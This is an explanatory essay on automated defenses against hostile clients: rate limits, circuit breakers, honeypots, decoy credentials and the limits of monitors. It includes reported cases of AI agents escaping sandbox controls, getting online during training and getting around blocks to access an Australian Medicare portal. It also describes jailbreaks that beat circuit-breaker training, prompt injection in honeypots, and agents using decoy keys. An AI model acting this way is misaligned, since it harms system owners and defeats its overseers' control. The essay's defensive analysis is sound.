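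*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle that keeps a list of up to five recently contacted machines and lets connections to them through at once. When the list is full, a connection to any other machine joins a delay queue. Once a second, the throttle releases the connection at the head of the queue, along with any others to the same destination, and replaces the oldest entry on the list with that destination. If the queue reaches 100 connections, the throttle blocks all further connections.

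A worm that tries *n* new machines a second adds *n* connections to the queue each second and loses about one, so the queue should fill in roughly 100/(*n* − 1) seconds. At 20 machines a second, that is 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.44 seconds with a test worm, which made only five connections in that time. They stopped Nimda, a real and much faster worm, in a quarter of a second, after one connection.

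The throttle is less effective against slower worms. In a 2003 article in Virus Bulletin, Williamson and his colleagues at Hewlett-Packard report that a worm trying two machines a second ran for 106 seconds and made 104 connections before the throttle stopped it. Since the throttle let through about one connection a second, a worm that tries only one new machine a second would never fill the queue and could contact 3,600 machines an hour.

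The throttle protects the machines that a worm on its host would attack next, but not the host itself. Its value to a network therefore depends on how many machines have it. Without throttles, Nimda infected all 16 machines on a test network in just over 20 minutes. Putting throttles on half the machines did not slow it. With throttles on three-quarters, it reached only about half the machines in the same time, and with throttles on all of them it did not spread.

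Ordinary users hardly noticed the throttle. In a two-month trial with three people, about 98% of more than 80,000 connections went through without delay, and the longest delay was a single wait of five seconds. The sample was small, but the design also limits the harm from mistakes, because a short burst of innocent connections is only briefly delayed unless a long backlog builds up and causes a shutdown.

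However, some healthy machines look infected because their normal work involves contacting many different machines quickly. The Virus Bulletin article lists network scanners, web crawlers (programs that visit large numbers of web pages) and DNS servers (which look up the numerical addresses behind internet names). According to the article, such machines would be difficult to throttle, and a worm could spread from them unchecked. An administrator who exempts them is using an identity trigger, and any worm that infects an exempt machine benefits from the exemption.

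### Closed, open and half-open

The throttle is both a rate limit and a circuit breaker, because its final step is to block everything once the queue is full. Software engineers use a more elaborate circuit breaker that can also restore service automatically. Nygard popularized it in *Release It!* (2007) as a way to stop programs from repeatedly calling a failed service, since those calls waste time and may prevent the service from recovering.

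The names of its three states come from electrical wiring, where a closed circuit carries current:

- **Closed:** Calls go through, and the breaker counts failures. After a set number, say five in a row, it opens.
- **Open:** The breaker refuses every call immediately. After a set time, say 30 seconds, it becomes half-open.
- **Half-open:** The breaker lets a trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and the count starts again. If it fails, the breaker opens for another 30 seconds.

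A defender could count suspicious events instead of failures. For example, the records server could suspend copying for every client after 50 requests for locked folders in a minute. It would not have to trace those requests to anyone, because the suspension applies to everyone. However, this also means one intruder can interrupt everybody's work.

An attacker may want to shut the records office, and can do so by sending 50 bad requests each time the breaker closes. Limits on failed logins have a similar weakness, since anyone who knows a colleague's username can lock the colleague out by entering ten wrong passwords. The half-open state is also less informative about an attacker than about a broken service, because an intruder can deliberately behave well during the trial and resume the attack afterward.

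### Stock-market halts

Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, and traders know the thresholds. This makes exchanges a good place to study how a known threshold affects behavior.

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day at any hour. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index reached the 7% threshold on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. The fall never reached 13%, although the index closed about 12% down on March 16.

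In China, the CSI 300 index of large companies fell 5% on January 4, 2016, the first trading day under a new circuit-breaker rule, which triggered a 15-minute halt. Soon after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%, which closed the market for the day. On January 7 the index hit both thresholds again, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of actual trading. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. It said the rule had not been the main cause of the falls, but that some investors had traded early as the index neared the threshold and so pushed it down faster.

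A trader who plans to sell this afternoon, but fears that a circuit breaker will halt trading before then, has a reason to sell now. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) uses a model to show that such early trades can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely, which economists call the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion with a newer model.

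The evidence from real markets is mixed. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) found that the prices of individual stocks in Taiwan accelerated toward their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of this near the lower limit. A working group of US exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts of March 2020 had calmed the market without causing harm. The group included the exchanges that operate the halts, but its conclusion is consistent with the record, since none of the four halts led to a second halt the same day.

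The position of the thresholds probably explains part of the difference. China's were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt traders had good reason to expect the second. The index had also fallen by more than 5%, the first threshold, on several days the previous summer.

A client of the records server can face the same incentive as those traders. If the partner firm expects a circuit breaker to cut off copying, it may tell its agent to fetch a month's files at once, which makes the cutoff more likely. A thief facing a limit of 60 requests a minute on each client has the opposite incentive, to stay just below it. This is easy to do with one client, whereas no single seller can keep a whole market above its threshold.

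### Circuit breakers inside a model

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "circuit breaker" for a method that trains language models to break off when they begin to produce harmful text, without counting anything. The training changes a model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text. On harmful examples, it pushes these representations away from the original model's, so that the answer turns into nonsense or stops. On harmless examples, it keeps them close to the original model's so that the model stays useful. The method cut the average success rate of a range of attacks by close to 90% on two small open models.

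Later attackers got past it. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), Li, Han and colleagues had people spread a harmful request over several conversation turns, with success rates above 70% against defenses of this kind. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of twelve defenses, including circuit breakers, and beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

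This device also requires someone to define harmful behavior by choosing the harmful examples, whereas the main attraction of a rate limit is that it needs no such definition.

### OpenAI's pause and Control Room

In July 2026, several OpenAI models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites that incident and early evidence that a coming model might reach the company's highest category of cyber risk. By then OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), under OpenAI's new procedures automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then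 pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

On September 20, an agent in training found a gap in its sandbox's network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

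After an incident, OpenAI paused the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until October 1. People decided on the pause; no threshold triggered it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to resume only after confirming its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, and to replace the model involved with one from a fresh training run.

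In November OpenAI described Control Room, a central off switch for its research systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains how it works in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training. If a job has to stop, they send its ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the system finds that the job no longer has permission to run and refuses the request. The shutdown can take up to 35 seconds because the system temporarily stores earlier permissions.

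OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes this switch as part of a wider set of safeguards. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that frontier training now runs without internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitors detect its model online. The switch works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. The table separates automatic responses from those that need a person.

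| Event | What happens | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet | The job stops and security staff receive a page | No |
| Monitors find other worrying behavior | An alert or an immediate pause, depending on the risk | Only after an alert |
| Staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes (August procedure) | Staff pause the run | Yes |
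| Control Room receives an order to stop a job | Output ends within 35 seconds | Sometimes, since monitors can also send the order |
| Control Room fails, or someone disables or tampers with it | Output stops for all the jobs it covers | No |
| A serious incident raises doubts about the safeguards | OpenAI pauses training more widely | Yes |

The 35 seconds are counted from the order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem. If Control Room had received an automatic order at the time of the September alert, the agent would have been online for almost 13 minutes instead of more than two and a half hours. At the records thief's rate of ten requests a second, that is still enough time for about 7,500 requests.

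Unlike the guard, OpenAI rarely has to work out whose activity it is looking at, because it is stopping its own numbered jobs on its own computers. It can also use a switch that stops everything when the switch itself breaks, because it would mostly lose research time. A hospital would be in a much worse position if its records became unavailable whenever the guard crashed.

### Busy clients and slow attackers

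Rate limits are a practical defense because they require tracking only a few numbers for each client, and a client slowed by mistake recovers within a minute of sending fewer requests. The defender must still decide what to count and where to set the limit, based on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. But these decisions are easier than defining theft, and the defender can test them on old traffic before using them.

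Rate limits mainly burden innocent clients with a lot of work to do. The partner firm may lose most of a night to a limit that a clerk never notices. Raising the partner's limit would help the firm, but it would also help the attacker whose instructions the partner's agent is following.

Patient attackers are a larger gap in rate limits. A human intruder who works slowly must spend hours paying attention, but an AI agent can request one record a second for months. Over 247 days, the average length of a breach in IBM's data, that pace would yield about 21 million records. Slowing a thief, whether through a general limit or by deliberately stalling a suspect, gives someone time to notice the theft. But a thief who stays below the limit won't trigger an alert, so the guard also needs a signal that a single careful request can set off.

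## Tripwires and honeypots

A thief who stays below every rate limit can still be exposed by a single request for something nobody has a reason to touch. Suppose the defender adds a file to the records server about a person who doesn't exist. No clerk's work should involve that person, so the guard can treat even one request for the file as suspicious, however slowly the client is reading, without having to judge whether the request looks like theft.

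Spitzner's *Honeypots* (2003) defines a honeypot as "an information system resource whose value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". In theory it should receive no traffic, so Spitzner concluded that any contact with it is "most likely" unauthorized or malicious. It also produces few alerts. In Spitzner's illustration, a defender might get ten a day instead of 10,000. But a honeypot detects only attackers who touch it. Some recognize decoys and avoid them, according to *SoK*, a survey of the field by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025).

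### Honeytokens and decoy passwords

In a mailing-list message, Paes de Barros (2003) coined the word *honeytoken* for decoy accounts, documents and other information. Spitzner illustrated the idea with a hospital in an article for the security company Symantec (2003). Hundreds of employees may have access to the patient database, and it is hard to track who is allowed to open which record. The hospital can add a fake record for "John F. Kennedy", and anyone who opens it is probably snooping. Thinkst's *Swipe right on our new credit card tokens!* (2023) describes a similar decoy for payment data. Thinkst supplies a valid card number, which the defender stores among the genuine ones, and notifies the defender if anyone tries to use it.

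*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) proposed adding decoys to password files. A website normally stores each password as a hash, a scrambled version that can be used to check a login but is hard to turn back into the password. A thief who copies the file can guess passwords, hash each guess and look for matches. Juels and Rivest would store 20 hashes for each user, one of the real password and 19 of decoys that the user never sees. A separate computer, the honeychecker, holds only the position of the real password in each list. If the real password is number 7 and someone tries to log in with number 12, the honeychecker raises an alarm.

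A thief who cracks all 20 hashes still has to guess which password is real. If the decoys are indistinguishable from the real password, the first login sets off the alarm 95% of the time. A thief who steals the honeychecker's data gets only a list of the real passwords' positions, which is useless without the password file.

Convincing decoys are hard to make. Random strings won't hide a password made from a pet's name and a year. But if the decoys resemble passwords the user might have chosen, someone who has never seen the file may type one and set off a false alarm. Huang, Bauer and Reiter (2024), in *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy*, studied attackers who know the same users' passwords from other sites. They found that when people choose their own passwords, existing methods of generating decoys cannot bring both false alarms and missed thefts close to their ideal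 rates. Das and Kundu (2025), in *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security*, report that major authentication platforms have still not adopted decoy passwords.

### From planting to revocation

The administrator of the records server could set up a decoy key in a few minutes. She would generate a random key in the same format as the real ones and never issue it to anyone. She would add the key and its planned location to the guard's watch list, then put it in an old configuration file that an intruder would probably search.

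Weeks later a client opens the file. The guard logs this but takes no other action, because backup software and virus scanners open every file too. Twenty seconds afterward, the client presents the decoy key and asks for personnel records. This is much stronger evidence, because the key is too long to guess, so someone must have read it and decided to use it. The guard sends staff an alert with the time, the client and the name of the file.

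It also revokes the client's access for 15 minutes, refusing even requests that carry a valid key. Staff use the time to check what else the client has done and call its owner. If they find an intruder, they extend the block, replace any real keys the intruder could have read, and plant a new decoy. If they find a mistake, they can let the block expire.

The administrator could have chosen a different response to the decoy password. The responses that Juels and Rivest list range from notifying an administrator, or letting the login continue on a honeypot, to shutting down the whole system until every user has a new password. The evidence is the same in each case, but a false alarm does more harm under some responses than others.

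### Innocent contact with bait

Honest people sometimes touch decoys. In an article for Symantec, Spitzner considers an employee who copies a decoy research plan. The employee may be stealing secrets or may be "confused" and looking in the wrong place, so the company needs other evidence of intent.

Ordinary software can also set off a decoy's alarm by mistake. A message signed Augusto (2003), on the mailing list where Paes de Barros had introduced honeytokens, warned that any program that reads a whole table of transactions will trigger any decoy row in it. The file on the nonexistent person has the same weakness, since a nightly backup copies it too.

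A decoy key avoids this problem because a program can copy the key without using it. But a security tester would use it, since testers are expected to try any keys they find, and the partner firm's agent would use it if the injected instructions said to. An attacker forging the bystander's requests could also present the key and get the bystander cut off. The alert is good evidence that someone used a key nobody had issued, but it doesn't show who used it or whether they meant any harm.

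### Ghifiardi's experiments

In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on AI agents in four studies, using a mock records server with a deliberate weakness. A debugging page displayed the real access key, which let a client export the records.

In the first study, Ghifiardi left the weakness in place and added decoys beside it, including a backup file with a decoy key and an outdated internal service. The agent ignored them all, read the real key on the debugging page, and exported the records in six requests, both when the decoys were static and when the internal service replied with endless false leads. With no decoys, it found the key but tried the wrong export addresses until its three minutes ran out. An agent with a working route to its goal may have no reason to explore, but Ghifiardi ran only one session of each kind, so the results can't show how often agents ignore decoys.

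Ghifiardi therefore put a decoy where the leak had been. The second study compared three versions of the server, with 20 sessions for each. In the *defended* version, the debugging page displayed a decoy key, and any client that used it lost access for 15 minutes.

| Version | What the debugging page returned | Sessions in which the agent exported real records | Sessions in which the server cut the agent off |
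|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The real key | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Hardened | An error message | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Defended | A decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The one agent that escaped revocation read the decoy key but presented a different key, which the server didn't recognize and refused. The agent spent its remaining turns requesting a page that didn't exist.

Ghifiardi matched the sessions in sets of three that shared a task and a random seed. In all 20 sets, the agent succeeded against the baseline server and failed against the defended one. If the defense made no difference, the chance that 20 differing pairs would all favor the same server, whichever it was, would be 2 × (½)²⁰, or about two in a million.

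Removing the leak in the hardened version prevented 20 thefts, as many as the version with the decoy, so the study gives no evidence that the decoy added any prevention. The decoy did help with detection, because the hardened server refused the agent without identifying it as an attacker. Detection could matter more on a real server, where an intruder who fails to get in one way will try another, and cutting the intruder off early may prevent a later theft. The study didn't test that possibility, because Ghifiardi's server had a single planted weakness and each agent could make only eight requests.

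The third study measured how quickly an alert could become a revocation. A script ran an attacking client and a legitimate one on Google Cloud. The attacker already held a valid key, so only detection could stop it. It logged in to a decoy service run by OpenCanary, an open-source honeypot program, which sent an alert to the records server. The server refused the attacker's export request at most 303 milliseconds after the login began. An earlier version took 266 milliseconds. After the refusal, the legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The server also rejected forged and replayed alerts, which an attacker could otherwise use to get other clients cut off. Each time comes from a single measurement under light traffic, but the results suggest that a server can cut off an attacker quickly without cutting off legitimate clients.

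In the fourth study, groups of agents attacked the server while another agent did legitimate work. In one run, three of the five attackers used the decoy key, and the server cut them off 39 to 59 seconds after displaying the key. The others kept their access. None of the agents exported any records, but this can't be attributed to the defense, because they had all been asking for an export address that didn't exist.

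In another run, the server revoked access for five of the six agents, including the legitimate one. That agent's instructions contained the correct key, but it visited the debugging page and used the key it found there instead. It lost 15 minutes, but its owner would have lost a computer if the server had responded with a wipe. Ghifiardi concluded that defenders should treat the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and should choose reversible effects.

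These results all come from one artificial server and two small models, with 4 billion and 9.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A more capable agent might stick to its assigned key more reliably, or it might be more resourceful about trying others. Even for the small model in the second study, 20 sessions without a theft are statistically compatible with a theft rate of up to 16%.

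### AI attackers on the open internet

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) set out to count the AI agents among real attackers. They put decoy servers with weak security on the internet and hid injected instructions in the login banner, the files and the replies to common commands. One instruction was to enter a secret command containing the name of the first US president.

The researchers assumed that a simple attack script could not follow such an instruction, and that a person could but would need several seconds. AI agents in their own tests typically replied within 1.7 seconds. The researchers therefore counted a visitor that obeyed as a potential AI agent, and one that obeyed quickly as a confirmed one. The timing check was necessary because one early visitor obeyed but often took more than ten seconds between commands, which suggested a person.

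The decoys in Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* project recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents in about three months. The latest counts on the project's dashboard, which run to December 2025, are 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. There was about one potential agent per 1.2 million interactions, and the 14 came from seven internet addresses.

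These numbers probably understate the use of AI even in 2025, since they exclude agents that ignored the injected instructions and attackers who used AI only to write a script. They also predate the automated attacks of 2026. More recently, Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reported nearly 10,000 attempted attacks on decoys that imitate AI services, and found attackers hijacking exposed AI services to run their own attack agents. Newer honeypots can also collect clues about which model an attacker is using, as Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) show in *Say Shibboleth*.

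### Tripwires for AI systems

Developers can also set traps for their own AI systems, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, developers would test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crossed some boundary. They could test its behavior, its abilities or the information inside it. They could also add honeypots to tempt a badly behaved system into revealing itself.

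Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that developers may not know what to look for, especially if the AI is trying to avoid detection. Conitzer instead proposes a tripwire that the AI wants to trip. The AI's main goal would be to shut itself down, and it would do useful work only as a second choice. The developers would place it in a deliberately weak sandbox, with a shutdown button just outside and a much stronger sandbox around both. For example, if they feared the AI might reach the internet, they could create a web page that shuts it down when anyone visits the page. If the AI gained access, it would go straight there.

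This tripwire responds to a dangerous ability before the AI uses it to do harm, so nobody has to define a hostile act. The developers must still list the dangerous abilities and provide an easy exit for each one. Conitzer warns that they might overlook an ability, that the AI might make large changes in the world before shutting down, and that people might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again.

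### Inducement and entrapment

Touching a decoy is weaker evidence of hostility if the defender persuaded the person to do it. *Confusion About Honeypots* (Spitzner, 2009) argues that honeypots don't entice anyone, because attackers have to go looking for them, but many defenders do make them attractive. Thinkst's motto is that its decoys should "look valuable", and Reworr and Volkov gave some of theirs web addresses that suggested a defense ministry. ITPro Today's *Security UPDATE, June 19, 2002* describes a more active lure, a fake laptop shop whose operators advertised in chat channels used by credit card thieves and promised to ship anywhere. Network World's *Liability and ethics of honeypots* compares setting up a vulnerable computer to baiting an animal, and asks whether honeypots provoke the hacking they record.

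Criminal law deals with this problem through the doctrine of entrapment. Officials entrap someone when they use "fraud or undue persuasion" to bring about the crime, according to a definition relayed by Netsurion, a security company. Entrapment is a defense for the accused, not an offense (Ranum 2002), so nobody can prosecute a company for entrapping a hacker. But the legal tests still help to decide what someone touching a decoy proves.

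To decide whether a defendant was entrapped, US federal courts ask whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met Sherman at a doctor's office where both were seeking treatment for drug addiction. The informer repeatedly asked Sherman to find him drugs, saying he was suffering, until Sherman gave in. The Supreme Court held that this was entrapment. Sherman had two earlier drug convictions, but they were five and nine years old, and the Court didn't accept them as proof that he was ready to sell. Courts in California and some other states ignore the defendant's character and ask whether the officers' conduct would probably have induced a normally law-abiding person to commit the crime. Under either test, police may simply offer someone an opportunity to commit a crime.

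Leaving a decoy key in a forgotten file only creates an opportunity to use it, but emailing the key to the partner firm as a new login is inducement. Reworr and Volkov's hidden instructions would also be inducement if a defender treated obeying them as a sign of hostility, because the defender would have told the client what to type. The researchers used obedience only to tell whether a visitor was an AI agent.

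Ghifiardi's legitimate agent is a harder case. Nobody urged it to use the decoy key, but it had an ordinary task and a valid key. It would probably have used the valid key or failed harmlessly without the bait. Under the federal test, it showed no sign of a prior disposition to steal. The California test depends on how often well-behaved agents take the same bait. Two legitimate agents in the study are known to have seen the bait, and one used it, but two cases are too few to estimate a rate.

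A defender can run an AI agent hundreds of times with and without the decoy to see whether the decoy itself prompts the behavior, which a court can't do with a defendant and an informer. If the partner firm's agent regularly responds to the decoy while doing legitimate work, the administrator should move the decoy or make it less tempting before letting it trigger any countermeasure. She would need to repeat the test whenever the partner switched to a new model.

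## Defining hostile behavior precisely

A defender who relies on decoys doesn't have to define theft. But the organization's real records have many legitimate uses, so to protect them the defender needs a rule that separates hostile requests from ordinary ones.

### Six kinds of definition

The simplest definition is a list of forbidden acts, such as copying more than two hundred consecutive records in a minute. Such a list is easy to read but includes only the attacks its writer thought of.

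In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed watching for departures from normal activity, reasoning that someone exploiting a weakness will use the system in unusual ways. Her model builds a statistical profile of each user, and one of its tests flags any measurement more than *d* standard deviations from that user's average. If a clerk opens an average of 40 records a day, with a standard deviation of 10, and *d* is set at 4, the test flags any day on which she opens more than 80. The test works without a list of attacks prepared in advance, but the profile describes what the clerk usually does, which may differ from what she is allowed to do.

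A third approach is to describe what a program is supposed to do and treat anything else as a violation. In *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems* (1997), Ko, Ruschitzka and Levitt wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with an administrator's full powers, and their monitor searched activity logs for operations outside those specifications. If a printing program edits the password file, the monitor can flag it even if the attacker used a previously unknown flaw. The method suits programs with a narrow job, like the tool that exports records from the server. An AI agent chooses its steps as it goes, so its intended behavior is much harder to specify.

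A defender can also define hostility by whether access was authorized, what harm the act caused, or what the person behind the client knew and wanted. All three definitions depend on facts that a log of requests may not contain, and the first makes identity relevant again.

Each of the six misses some hostile acts on the records server and catches some innocent ones:

| Definition | A hostile act it misses | An innocent act it catches |
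|---|---|---|
| Forbidden acts (over 200 consecutive records a minute) | A thief copies the records in random order | An archivist exports a whole series before an office move |
| Departure from normal activity | A clerk has stolen five records a day since her first week | An accountant opens hundreds of files during an annual audit |
| Violation of a specification | A thief with a stolen key uses the export tool exactly as its makers intended | The export tool writes to a new folder after an update that nobody added to the specification |
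| Access without authorization | A clerk sells files that her job entitles her to read | An employee opens her usual folder after a clerical error canceled her permission |
| Harm caused | An intruder installs a backdoor and hasn't used it yet | An administrator's faulty update corrupts a hundred records |
| State of mind | An AI agent breaks into a folder because that is the quickest way to finish a harmless task | A clerk who hopes to sell files someday opens the ones she was assigned |

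Combining definitions doesn't remove these errors. If the guard acts only when copying is both abnormal and unauthorized, it spares the accountant but misses a thief who copies at a normal pace. If either condition is enough, it catches that thief but also acts against the accountant.

### The Red Cross criteria

Military lawyers have faced the same drafting problem. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the treaties that contain this rule don't define direct participation. The International Committee of the Red Cross offered a definition in its *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009), after several years of meetings with experts.

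Under the guidance, a civilian's act must meet three criteria. The *threshold of harm* requires that the act be likely to damage one side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or objects protected from direct attack. *Direct causation* requires that the act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, cause the harm in one step. *Belligerent nexus* requires that the act be specifically designed to cause such harm in support of one side and to the detriment of another.

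The guidance applies these criteria to a civilian driving a truck full of ammunition. Driving it to a firing position at the front counts as direct participation because the delivery is an integral part of the fighting there, but driving it from a factory to a port doesn't, because too many steps separate the drive from any particular harm. Critics dispute where to draw this line. In *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2010), the legal scholar Michael Schmitt argued that the one-step test wrongly protects people who assemble improvised bombs.

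Belligerent nexus concerns the purpose of the act, so a soldier normally doesn't have to work out how each participant feels about the war. The guidance makes an exception for people who have no idea what part they are playing, such as a driver unaware that the truck contains a remote-controlled bomb.

If data theft replaces military harm, the criteria sort the four clients well. The thief meets all three. The security tester lacks the nexus because the copying is done for the organization's benefit, and the bystander has done nothing. The partner firm is like the unwitting driver. But these answers depend on facts about purpose and knowledge, and the guard has only four identical sets of requests. Under the guidance, soldiers are to presume in cases of doubt that a civilian is protected. If the guard followed the same presumption, it could almost never wipe a computer, because the requests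 alone leave nearly every case in doubt.

### Cohen's proof about viruses

A better program could apply a definition more accurately, but for some definitions, even clear ones, no program can be right every time. The computer scientist Fred Cohen proved this for viruses in *Computer Viruses* (1984). He defined a virus by its behavior, as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one.

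The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose there is a perfect detector, which examines any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
2. A programmer writes a new program, *P*, that contains a copy of the detector and runs it on *P* itself.
3. If the detector answers "virus", *P* stops without infecting anything. If it answers "not a virus", *P* infects other programs.
4. Either answer is therefore wrong, so the perfect detector can't exist.

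The same construction works for wiping a disk, or for any other action a programmer can make *P* take on one answer and avoid on the other. A guard that inspects a client's software before letting it connect therefore can't correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will steal records.

The proof doesn't rule out useful detectors, since a detector could still correctly classify nearly all the programs that people actually write. A detector can also eliminate either missed viruses or false alarms by making more of the other error. For example, it will never miss a virus if it flags every program.

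Cohen's result concerns predicting what a program will do from its code. A behavioral trigger has the advantage that it can wait for the program to act. Once *P* has infected another file, a monitor only has to detect the change. The drawback is that the monitor has to wait, and Fred Schneider, another computer scientist, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce.

### What a monitor can enforce

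In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered a monitor that watches a program's actions one at a time and can intervene only by halting the program before its next action. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only *safety properties*. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of events, and nothing that happens afterward can undo the violation.

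One such rule for the records server is that a client may not export anything after opening a sealed folder. The guard needs to remember a single fact about each client, namely whether it has opened a sealed folder yet. Suppose a client makes these requests:

1. Open the invoices folder.
2. Export the invoices.
3. Open a sealed folder.
4. Open the invoices folder again.
5. Export the invoices again.

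The guard allows the export at step 2 because the client hasn't yet opened a sealed folder. It records at step 3 that the client has opened one, and halts the client just before step 5. It doesn't need to predict what the client will do later, and it never stops a client that is following the rule.

A different rule might require any client that exports a batch of records to sign for it eventually. A client that hasn't signed after a week may still sign the next day, so no finite record can prove that it has broken the rule. A guard that halts the client after a week may therefore stop one that would have complied, but a guard that keeps waiting may never get the signature.

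With a 24-hour deadline, the guard could detect violations but still couldn't prevent them, because the deadline passes even if the guard halts the client. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2013), by David Basin and colleagues, accounts for this by distinguishing events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A policy must therefore be a safety property to be enforceable in this way, but some safety properties still aren't enforceable.

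A more powerful monitor can enforce the signature rule. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker described one in *Edit Automata* (2005). An *edit automaton* can halt a program, hold back its actions or insert new ones. When a client asks for a batch of records, the guard sets the batch aside and releases it only if the client signs. This works only if the client can manage without the records until then, since a client that must inspect a batch before signing would wait forever.

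Neither kind of monitor can enforce a rule against copying records for a dishonest purpose, because the thief and the tester produce the same events. Authorization is easier to check because the organization can record it. If a manager logs an approval before each test, "no bulk export without a logged approval" becomes a safety property, and the guard can enforce it. However, the guard would be relying on the log, which may contain mistakes or an approval a thief obtained by fraud.

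A person's state of mind produces no log entry. An AI agent's state of mind sometimes leaves a trace, because many agents write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI monitors this reasoning in its own models. But the agent's operator holds that text, and the server the agent contacts receives only the requests.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model on research questions. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics but had difficulty finding them, according to the company's statement, much of which appears in Gibson (2026), *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*.

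Early on June 19, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts that the agent then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website run by the agency Services Australia that produces reports on the country's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs, and emailed Services Australia on September 10.

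Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public two weeks later. He called it unauthorized access because the agent had reached non-public files and had done so by getting around blocks that had repeatedly stopped its requests. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports that Albanese also sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offense and whether to involve the federal police.

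Some security researchers doubted that the agent had needed to break in. Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, examined old copies of the site's code in a public web archive. The portal had required no login for more than a decade. An upgrade in March 2025 added a login page but also switched on guest access, which signs visitors in automatically. The site's code then sent anyone who wanted the statistics to the guest endpoint, which accepted requests without a password. The code also revealed the server's internal folder structure, and the portal routinely saved chart images to a temporary folder. These facts could innocently explain the internal file names and written files that the government had mentioned. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it was "still unclear" whether the incident was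 a hack in the normal sense.

Three days later, OpenAI published a fuller and more damaging account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), which apologizes because the company's models accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to". In the Medicare portal, the model had run commands, written files, and retrieved statistics, internal files and credentials. The September 10 email had said there was no evidence that it accessed credentials. OpenAI still found no sign that the model had opened anyone's medical records.

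The archived code and OpenAI's account are compatible. In the email, which Information Age quotes, OpenAI wrote that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting interface, "without a private account or password". Anyone could probably reach the interface, and the agent used it to give the server instructions that the server should have rejected. Permission to use the interface would not have included permission to run those instructions. Services Australia's security staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15.

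Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee on October 6 that the breach was accidental and "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. The government was still considering whether the access was illegal.

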